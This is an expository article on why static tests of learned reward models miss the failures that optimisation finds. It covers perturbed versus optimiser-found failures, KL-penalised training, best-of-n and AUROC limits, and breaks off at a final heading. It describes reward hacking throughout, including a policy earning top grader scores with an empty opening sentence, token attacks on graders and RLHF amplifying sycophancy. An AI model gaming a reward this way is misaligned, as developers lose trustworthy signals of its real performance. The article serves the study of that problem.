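# Random failures versus optimizer-found failures in testing learned reward models

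## What reward models are and where their test failures come from

A reward model is a learned function that scores an output or a course of action. Developers use one when human judges would be too slow or expensive and success has no simple measure, for instance to grade a chatbot's answers, the steps of a mathematical solution or a video of a robot at work. They use the scores to train another AI system or select its behaviour, so scoring errors can cause errors in that behaviour. Developers therefore test a reward model before relying on it, usually on a fixed set of good and bad examples.

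Suppose the developers of a reward model that grades mathematics scramble a thousand correct solutions, by changing numbers or swapping the questions, and every scrambled solution gets a low score. When they then train a language model to write solutions that score highly, it may still arrive at a kind of answer that the test didn't include, one that reads fluently but is wrong. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an openly available grader. The grader gave much lower scores when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, but it was less reliable when the whole question was different. A language model trained against it ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which received the top score without solving anything. How well, then, does a good result on scrambled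 solutions predict the failures that training will expose?

### Policies, trajectories and scores

Researchers call the system that acts or answers the *policy*, and one complete run of its behaviour a *trajectory*. A robot's trajectory is one attempt at a task, and a language model's is one written answer. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat the text so far as the state and each added token (a word or piece of a word) as an action that produces the next state. Writing has no built-in reward like the winner of a board game, so developers have to build the reward from data. The *true reward* is what the reward model is meant to measure. Experimenters use a checked answer, the state of a simulator or a stronger reward model in its place.

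Reward models differ in how often they give a score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish an outcome reward, given once at the end of an answer, from a step-level reward. A *process reward model* gives step-level rewards, one for each step in a chain of reasoning. Someone then has to combine these scores into a single number. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score for the Qwen grader, which looks for the first mistake. An answer that makes no mathematical claim contains no wrong step, which explains how an empty sentence could score so highly.

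The usual training data are pairwise preferences. For a prompt $x$, a person or an automatic check marks one answer as chosen, $y_c$, and another as rejected, $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give as the standard one, turns the two scores into a probability that the first answer wins:

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}}$$

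Training adjusts the reward model $r$ to make the recorded choices probable, which amounts to lowering the average of this loss over all pairs:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}\right)$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 0, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With the scores reversed, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, and it doesn't directly constrain the scores of answers unlike any in the data. There are a great many such answers, since a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^H$ texts of $H$ tokens. Pan and colleagues point out that as a policy trains, it moves further from the texts that the reward model learned on.

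### Putting the scores to use

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* selection, which does not change the policy. The policy writes $n$ answers, and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, describes this as a method mainly for reasoning tasks such as code and mathematics. With a larger $n$, a rare answer with an undeserved high score is more likely to appear and be selected.

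Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces trajectories, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely next time. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the *initial policy* $\pi_0$, the policy as it stood before this training. The new policy $\pi$ then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

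The first term is the average score. The second is the KL distance, which measures in nats how far the new policy's outputs have moved from the old one's and is zero when nothing has changed. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, while a small one lets it move further away. Neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning uses any information about why a trajectory scored well. Researchers call it *overoptimization* when the score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

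### The standard static test

In a static test, the reward model scores a fixed set of examples, with no optimization against it. For text, the common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one, so guessing scores 50%. Malik and colleagues made the task harder by setting one correct answer against three wrong ones for most of their 1,865 prompts, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. Tests of process reward models are more detailed. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes ProcessBench as a test in which the grader must find the earliest wrong step in a solution or conclude that every step is correct.

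Researchers often report the AUROC when the examples are successes and failures without natural pairs, as in robotics. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation.

Both measures depend on which failures are in the set. If 95 of 100 failures score below every success and the other five score just like successes, the AUROC is 0.975 and the grader looks excellent. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general identity that the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of failure, weighted by the number of failures of that kind in the test. A policy in training may produce these kinds of failures in different proportions.

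### Four sources of failures

The source of the bad examples therefore matters. A *random or perturbed failure* is a bad trajectory that somebody makes without consulting the reward model. For example, Tiwari and colleagues paired a question about the length of a red rope with a solution about a man who walks three miles to work. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) does the same with robot videos. It turns a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot into a failure by pairing it with the command "clean the pot on the stove". Pure noise and the output of an untrained policy also belong in this category.

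Policies also fail without anyone trying to make them fail. A language model may make an arithmetic error, or a robot may miss a drawer's handle and fail to open it. ProcessBench collects natural errors of the first kind, with human annotations showing where each occurs. These failures come from particular policies, and a stronger or differently trained policy may fail in other ways.

*Attacker-found failures* come from a deliberate search for inputs that make the reward model err. Tiwari and colleagues took flawed solutions and searched for extra tokens that raised their scores, using the grader's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the score. Against the most vulnerable grader, the most effective strings consisted largely of formatting and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". For a robot, a similar search might vary camera images or object positions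 to find a scene that scores as an open drawer while the drawer is closed.

An *optimizer-found failure* is one that a policy reaches when someone trains it, or selects its outputs, only for a high score. The empty opening sentence is an example from mathematics. In robotics, Luo and colleagues used a reward model called Robometer to fine-tune a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The trained policy opened that drawer more often, but it also opened the upper drawer more often, a mistake that scored almost as well as opening the correct one.

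Attacks and optimization both exploit mistakes in the reward model, and writers on reward hacking tend to discuss them together, as *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, does. But their goals differ. An attacker looks for a trajectory that is wrong and scores highly, and Tiwari and colleagues made sure theirs were wrong by starting from wrong solutions. Training only pushes a policy toward a higher score. If correct solutions are the easiest way to get one, the policy will write correct solutions, and a weakness elsewhere in the reward model may never matter. If some mistake scores as well and is easier to learn, the policy will make that mistake. A successful attack therefore proves that high-scoring errors exist, but not that training would reach them, and a failed attack is evidence only about the kind of change the attacker tried.

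The token attack needed access to the grader's internals and produced strings that no one would write, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the grader's scores and produces natural text. A KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the model it started from, a constraint the attack did not have.

These four labels describe how someone obtained a failure, and the same behaviour can appear under more than one label. In the drawer experiment, the robot sometimes opened the wrong drawer before any training on the reward model. A test built from its ordinary failures would have included this mistake, which training later made more common, but most of the test would have been attempts in which little happened.

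### Why perturbed failures are so common

Robot learning researchers have used noise to produce bad examples before. An earlier method, T-REX, from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learned a reward from trajectories that somebody had to rank from worst to best. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed the need for a supplied ranking with D-REX, which they introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. D-REX first trains a policy to copy some demonstrations. At each moment, the copy then takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and its own action otherwise. More noise should mean worse behaviour, so D-REX ranks the trajectories by noise level. For simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels with five runs at each, which gave them 100 ranked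 trajectories.

Builders of language benchmarks insert mistakes more deliberately. For PRMBench, a 6,216-case test of process reward models, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o rewrite fully correct mathematical solutions to contain a specified type of error, such as circular reasoning, a missing premise or a theorem from the wrong domain. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) corrupted half of their solutions by asking a language model for a plausible calculation error, a logical inversion or a flipped sign in the middle. One part of RewardBench 2 changes the question instead. A language model slightly rewrites the user's prompt, and answers to the altered prompt serve as off-topic answers to the original.

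Robotics researchers often make failures artificially because they have too few real ones. Every episode that Lee and colleagues used from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations, was a success. Failed attempts are also hard to label, since progress can rise and fall several times within one attempt, and *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes frame-by-frame labels for them as expensive. Both teams made failures out of successes by pairing videos with instructions for other tasks. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short, and Liang and colleagues played them partly backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

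A test designer can make many bad trajectories from one good one by introducing errors, and each label follows from how the trajectory was made. The designer can also choose the type of error and keep the style constant, so that a grader cannot pass the test by spotting clumsy prose.

Training on such failures can also help, though the evidence is limited. When Lee and colleagues left their manufactured failures out of training, the average error across their benchmark rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on a five-point scale. But the error barely changed on the benchmark's one subset of natural robot runs, which people scored. The other subsets came from the same manufacturing process as the training data, so the gain mainly shows that a reward model can learn to recognize failures made that way.

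### Perturbed trajectories that still succeed

Ranking runs by how much noise was added to the policy gives correct labels only if more noise makes performance worse. Brown and colleagues found that the copied policy performed about as well as the demonstrator with a little noise. On average, its performance then declined almost steadily to random behaviour, but individual runs varied, so two runs at neighbouring noise levels can be ranked in the wrong order. T-REX can tolerate some such errors, and in one simulated locomotion task it coped with about 15% of its pairs being in the wrong order. A follow-up, *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), estimated the relation between noise and performance from data instead of assuming it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also cautions that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more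 complex domains.

Written solutions carry the same risk. An edit meant to introduce an error can leave the answer correct, for example by changing a number that the solution never uses. Five volunteers checked a tenth of PRMBench and judged a little over 92% of the modifications correct and reasonable. Conversely, Shihab and colleagues reordered the steps of solutions in a way that should have kept them valid, but annotators found 11.3% of a sample invalid.

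A robot video paired with a new instruction may happen to satisfy it. Lee and colleagues told their command-writing model to avoid goals that already held at the start of the video, had a second model reject wrong labels, and had a person check every example in the test set. Liang and colleagues note that operators sometimes keep recording for several frames after finishing the task, so a clip that stops just before the end of the video can still show a completed task.

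If a success is mislabelled as a failure, it counts against a grader that scores it correctly in a test, and in training it teaches the reward model to mark good behaviour down. Checking the labels reduces both problems, but it also reduces coverage. Shihab and colleagues discarded ambiguous corruptions, and Lee and colleagues discarded every test example that their annotator did not confirm. Reward models are plausibly most likely to go wrong on borderline trajectories like these.

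## How optimization changes which failures matter, in theory

Under optimization, the weight of each kind of failure depends on how often the initial policy produces it and how highly the reward model scores it. For training with a KL penalty, an exact formula gives this weight, so we can calculate the effect of a given scoring mistake.

In a simple example, 20% of an initial policy's answers to a question are successes, which the reward model scores at 0.7. Another 79% are plain failures, which score 0.1. The last 1% are high-scoring failures, wrong answers that score 0.9.

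### The formula for the optimized policy

The KL distance is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. Both terms of the training objective are therefore averages over the same outputs, and they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

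The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. Its probability for each output is the initial probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The quantity $1/\beta$ measures the strength of the optimization.

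Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief, with the initial policy as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring output, even if the reward model is perfect. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories. The formula fits text well because the policy chooses every token, but it is only approximate for a robot, whose policy doesn't control how objects slip or fall.

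Scoring errors enter the formula the same way quality does. If a score $r$ is the true reward plus an error, then $e^{r/\beta}$ is a factor for the true reward times a factor for the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar split and gives a case where training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive on the training data.

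### Weak optimization favours above-average scores

Adding up the formula over a class of outcomes $c$, such as the high-scoring failures, gives the probability of the whole class. Differentiating its logarithm shows how fast the class grows as optimization gets stronger:

$$\frac{d \log p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

Both averages are over the policy's current outputs, so a class begins to grow exactly when its mean score among the initial policy's outputs exceeds their overall mean. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this condition for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Luo and colleagues used the same condition to predict which mistakes robots would learn.

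In the example, successes and high-scoring failures both score above the initial policy's average of 0.228, so both become more common. At $1/\beta = 1$, successes have risen from 20% to 31% and high-scoring failures from 1% to 1.9%. Training would appear to be going well to anyone watching the success rate. The high-scoring failures would become more common at first even if they scored 0.5, less than the successes, because they would mostly displace plain failures, which score 0.1.

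The overall mean is the right comparison only when any outcome can replace any other. A language model doesn't choose its prompts, so an answer competes only with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose honest attempts at a hard question score 0.1 and a confident bluff scores 0.4. Optimization will make the bluff more common on that question even if answers to all questions average 0.5. A test that pools all prompts would miss this because the bluff scores below the overall average.

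Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection with increasing n made sycophantic answers more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The average scores thus predicted whether sycophantic answers would become more or less common, but not their rate. The answers used to compute the averages came from a different model than the answers used in best-of-n selection, so the test was not circular.

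### Strong optimization favours the top scores

As optimization continues, the average score rises, so a class of answers needs a higher score to keep growing. In the example, the share of successes grows until the average reaches their score of 0.7. This happens at $1/\beta \approx 6.8$, where 79% of answers are successes. Beyond that point, the share of successes falls as high-scoring failures replace them.

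| Optimization | Successes | High-scoring failures | Plain failures | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 1.0% | 79.0% | 0 |
| $1/\beta = 1$ | 31.0% | 1.9% | 67.1% | 0.04 |
| $1/\beta = 6.8$ | 79.3% | 15.4% | 5.3% | 1.37 |
| $1/\beta = 10$ | 72.5% | 26.8% | 0.7% | 1.78 |
| $1/\beta = 20$ | 26.8% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 3.22 |
| Best of 16 | 82.8% | 14.9% | 2.3% | 1.50 |
| Best of 64 | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 2.34 |
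| Best of 256 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.0% | 4.11 |

The ratio of high-scoring failures to successes is $0.05\,e^{0.2/\beta}$, where 0.05 is the initial ratio (1% to 20%) and 0.2 is the gap between their scores. The two classes are equally common at $1/\beta \approx 15$. Making the failures a hundred times rarer would only move that point to about 38, because it depends on the logarithm of the initial ratio. When $1/\beta$ exceeds about 22, the optimized policy fails more often than the initial one did.

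This cannot be predicted from average scores alone. Failures average 0.11 overall, far below the successes at 0.7, so judging by the means, failure as a whole should shrink. It does at first, but $e^{r/\beta}$ increasingly favours the highest scores within each group. Shapira and colleagues note that rare, very high scores can reverse the direction the means suggest.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, examined the same effect for answers of continuously varying quality. They assumed that the score depends only on true quality, distorted that relation in different parts of the quality range, and calculated the result of optimization exactly. When the reward model ranked the best answers in reverse order, the policy looked acceptable at small KL distances, but its win rate collapsed at larger ones. When the reward model ranked the top 10% correctly and misgraded the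 rest, the win rate approached the optimum at moderate distances. Their assumption excludes the example above, in which equally wrong answers get 0.1 and 0.9. Still, the conclusion applies to most perturbed failures, because a scrambled solution that scores near the bottom tests the part of the scale that least affects the optimized policy.

### Best-of-n depends on the order of scores

Best-of-n returns a high-scoring failure whenever the $n$ answers include one, which has probability $1 - 0.99^n$. It returns a success when the answers include at least one success and no high-scoring failure, which has probability $0.99^n - 0.79^n$. The success rate peaks at 83% when $n = 14$ and falls to 53% by $n = 64$.

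Shapira and colleagues give the general rule that best-of-n selection multiplies an output's initial probability by $n\,U^{n-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the initial policy's outputs that score no higher. Only the order of the scores matters. If the high-scoring failures got 0.701 instead of 0.9, best-of-n would select them just as often, while the KL-penalized policy at $1/\beta = 20$ would produce them 5% of the time instead of 73%. Rarity protects better against best-of-n than against KL-penalized optimization. A failure with probability 1% has an even chance of being selected at $n = 69$, and one with probability 0.01% only at about $n = 6{,}900$.

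Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value. They state a theorem that, as $n$ grows, the true reward under best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. This is too general, because the true reward can reverse twice. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a success that scores 0.95. The success rate then rises to 83%, falls to about 5% and climbs back to 63% at $n = 10{,}000$. A single reversal does describe the original example, where quality first rises with the score and then falls.

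### Why a high AUROC can hide the failure

The overall AUROC averages the figures for each class of failure, weighted by the class's share $\lambda_k$ of the failures in the test:

$$A = \sum_k \lambda_k A_k$$

Here $A_k$ is the AUROC of successes against class $k$ alone. In the example, high-scoring failures make up 1 in 80 of the initial policy's failures. The reward model wrongly scores every high-scoring failure above every success, but it scores every plain failure below every success, so its AUROC is still $\frac{1}{80}\times 0 + \frac{79}{80}\times 1 = 0.9875$.

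The identity also limits how low a class's AUROC can be. Since no $A_k$ exceeds 1, each must be at least $1 - (1-A)/\lambda_k$. With an overall AUROC of 0.9875, a class that makes up half the failures must have an AUROC of at least 0.975. For a class that makes up 1.25% of them, the lower limit is zero, so its AUROC could be anything.

A second reward model scores every failure 0.1 and 98.75% of the successes 0.7, but wrongly gives the remaining successes 0. Its AUROC is also 0.9875, yet at $1/\beta = 20$, training against it produces successes more than 99.9% of the time, because its mistakes are all at the bottom of the scale. Two reward models with the same AUROC can thus lead to nearly perfect behaviour or to 73% failure.

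A test built from perturbed answers may contain no high-scoring failures. In that case, the first reward model has an AUROC of exactly 1, whether the test has a hundred examples or a million. Adding examples makes the estimate more precise, but the AUROC still measures only how well the model separates good answers from plain failures.

In medicine and fraud detection too, a good overall score can hide failures on a subgroup. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) splits the AUROC into separate terms for pairs of patients within a group and pairs across groups. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) warns that a fraud detector with an overall AUC of 0.95 can still fail on one cluster of cases. Pathologists call this hidden stratification, and *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) mentions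 performance differences of more than 20% between subsets. A diagnostic tool that fails on 1% of patients harms about 1% of patients, as long as the mix of patients stays the same. But training a policy against a reward model changes the mix of outputs, so a mistake on 1% of outputs can come to affect most of them.

### The KL cost of a rare failure

A KL penalty makes it harder for optimization to turn a rare behaviour into a common one. If the original policy produces an outcome with probability $p$, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/p)$ nats from the original. This minimum is 4.6 nats for a failure with probability 1% and 13.8 nats for one with probability one in a million. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. At $n = 256$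 this bound is 4.5 nats, almost enough to make the 1% failure certain.

Producing strings found by a deliberate attack can require a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token sequences that an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score highly. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 7B-chat. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by roughly 0.02. Training with a KL penalty would therefore give a policy almost no incentive to produce such a string, whereas a fluent mistake that the policy already makes once in a hundred answers can become more common with little added divergence. Predicting whether training will produce a failure found by an attack therefore also requires the failure's probability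 under the initial policy.

The cost also depends on how large scoring errors can get. Kwa and colleagues write the score as true reward plus error and distinguish light-tailed from heavy-tailed errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Suppose a policy adds about 10 points to its average score by producing outputs with an error of at least $x$ a fraction $10/x$ of the time:

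| Chance of an error above $x$ | KL cost at $x = 1{,}000$ | KL cost at $x = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{-x}$ (light tail) | about 10 nats | about 10 nats |
| $x^{-3}$ (heavy tail) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |

If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can get the same gain with almost no KL distance by exploiting larger errors less often. Its other outputs hardly change, so the true reward stays where it was while the score rises without limit. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

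Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models. For one of them, Starling, scores on 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed, which suggests light tails, but the result on 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous. They also note that training would not necessarily find the policies their theorem describes, and that a bounded score rules them out.

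Scores in the worked example never exceed 0.9, so they are bounded and light-tailed, yet most answers are still failures at 3.2 nats. The favourable theorem does not apply because it requires errors to be independent of quality, and in the example all the top scores go to wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues say that this independence seems not to hold in practice.

### Average error and coverage

Coverage arguments ask when a small average error on one set of outputs guarantees a small average error on another. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the size of the scoring error on output $y$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

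$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] \le \sqrt{C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\Delta^2]}, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is 1 when the new policy is the same as the old one. It is large when the new policy often produces outputs that the old one rarely produced, and infinite when the old one never produced them.

In the example, suppose a high-scoring failure should have scored 0.1 like any other failure, so the error is 0.8 on 1% of outputs and zero elsewhere. The average error under the initial policy is then 0.008. At $1/\beta = 10$, the coefficient $C$ is 9.8 and the average error rises to 0.21, against a bound of 0.25. For a policy that produces only high-scoring failures, $C$ is 100, and the average error and the bound are both 0.8.

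Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this reasoning to bound how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy. One term in their bound shrinks as $1/n$, because more draws make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The other grows as $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared error under the initial policy, because selection can multiply an output's probability by up to $n$. In their experiments, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as $n$ increased, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern. Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that no selection method can avoid a loss of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ in the worst case, with $C$ now measured for the comparison policy.

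A different penalty can reduce the damage. Huang and colleagues propose one based on the chi-squared distance, which makes an output's weight grow linearly with its score instead of exponentially. With this penalty at its best setting, 94% of outputs in the example are successes and 6% are high-scoring failures, while successes peak at 79% under the KL penalty. High-scoring failures take over under the chi-squared penalty too if it is too weak. So the same reward model can be safe with one optimizer and unsafe with another, even though its test results are the same.

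*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves a lower bound on the true reward after optimization, based on the correlation between score and true reward under the initial policy. The bound rises with the gain in score and falls with the chi-squared distance from the initial policy, which for single answers equals $C - 1$. In the example, where the correlation is 0.95, the theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 68% at $1/\beta = 10$, and the actual rate is 72.5%. At $1/\beta = 20$ it guarantees about 27%, which is almost exactly the actual rate, so the policy fails about three times in four despite the high initial correlation.

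For behaviour that unfolds over time, the distance between policies has to be measured by the situations they reach. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that gave only slightly less insulin than the initial one at each moment but led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Small changes at each step can therefore take a robot or another agent to states where nobody has checked the reward model.

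### Where the formula stops applying

The formula multiplies initial probabilities, so an outcome that starts at probability zero stays there. Shapira and colleagues show that for two classes, the shift is proportional to the product of their initial probabilities. That product is close to zero when the initial policy almost never shows the behaviour. Best-of-n does have this limit, because it only selects from what the initial policy writes.

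Reinforcement learning adjusts parameters that affect many outputs at once, so rewarding one behaviour can make related ones more likely, including some that no sample from the initial policy would contain. For this reason, Luo and colleagues call the formula a first-order description of full fine-tuning. For example, a robot that learns to push harder on a handle may later learn to shake the whole cabinet, which a check of the initial policy's outputs would not have revealed.

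Training can also fall short of the optimum given by the formula, because the optimum accounts for every possible output and a training run uses only the outputs it samples. Each of Luo and colleagues' main runs used 5,040 attempts, so a behaviour with an initial probability of one in a million would almost certainly not have appeared unless training had first made it more likely. The formula might assign such a behaviour a high probability even though the trained policy never produces it. The formula is most useful for failures that are uncommon but already appear in samples.

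### When random tests are enough

The same arguments show when a test on random failures is sufficient. In the simplest case, the reward model's error is at most $\delta$ on every output. The policy with the highest average score is then within $2\delta$ of the best achievable true reward, however strong the optimization. But a finite sample can support such a bound only if there is some further reason to expect similar errors on untested outputs. For example, the task may have few ways to fail, and the test may include them all.

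With weak optimization, a test on the initial policy's outputs is informative even without that bound. Best-of-4 can make any failure at most four times as common. In the example, it raises successes from 20% to 57% and high-scoring failures from 1% to just under 4%. Under a KL penalty with scores between 0 and 1, optimization can multiply an output's probability by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 at $1/\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $1/\beta = 10$.

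These limits apply to perturbed failures only if the perturbations produce the same kinds of outputs as the policy, at comparable rates. For text, pure noise formally meets the coverage requirement because random tokens can produce any answer. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular 20-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-94}$, so the coverage coefficient is far too large for the bound to be useful. Corrupted solutions are much closer to real answers, but if the corruption process never produces a fluent mistake that the policy makes 1% of the time, the coefficient is infinite.

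## Training experiments in which the true score is known

Checking these predictions in a real training run requires the true reward of every output, and collecting enough human judgements to track it throughout training would be very expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold model, and treated its score as the true reward.

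### The gold-model experiment

The initial policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score is labeled as preferred. The experimenters train smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels. They then optimize a policy against one proxy without using the gold model. They score the policy's outputs with both the proxy and the gold model and plot the two average scores against the KL distance from the initial policy.

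Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), proxies with 3 million to 3 billion, and a policy with 1.2 billion. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held out a tenth of them as a static test of the proxies. The held-out pairs were ordinary answers from the policy, so they should be closer than scrambled answers to the outputs seen in optimization.

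Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL distance, they fitted the gain in gold score with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients depend on the proxy and on the optimization method. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ the later loss. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

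| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain in gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL distance at which the gain is gone | 4 times that of the peak | 7.4 times that of the peak |

For example, if the true score under best-of-n peaks at 4 nats (about 150 answers per prompt), the whole gain would be gone at 16 nats (about 24 million answers). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

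Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Equal KL distances therefore don't mean equal amounts of optimization across methods. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score.

The fall in gold score also rules out the simplest kind of error. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$. Each extra point of proxy score would then bring, on average, this fraction of a point in gold score:

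$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction is always positive, so the policy's true score would rise less than its proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where more text helps.

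### Proxy size, data and penalties

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a smaller decline in them. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell as the proxies grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. More data helped beyond that point, but no equally simple formula described the size of the improvement. Four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, but four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially.

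Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

A KL penalty kept the policy closer to the initial policy, much as ending the training early would, but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares the penalty with a method that keeps the policy in the region covered by the reward model's training data. Under the KL penalty, the gold score rose consistently only close to the initial policy, while the other method avoided overoptimization at larger distances, so distance from the initial policy is an imperfect guide to where the reward model's scores are reliable.

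Another option is to retrain the reward model on fresh labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if the coefficients stayed the same in each round. Since $\log k$ grows slowly, most of the benefit would come from the first few rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

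### Reward models that agree on held-out data

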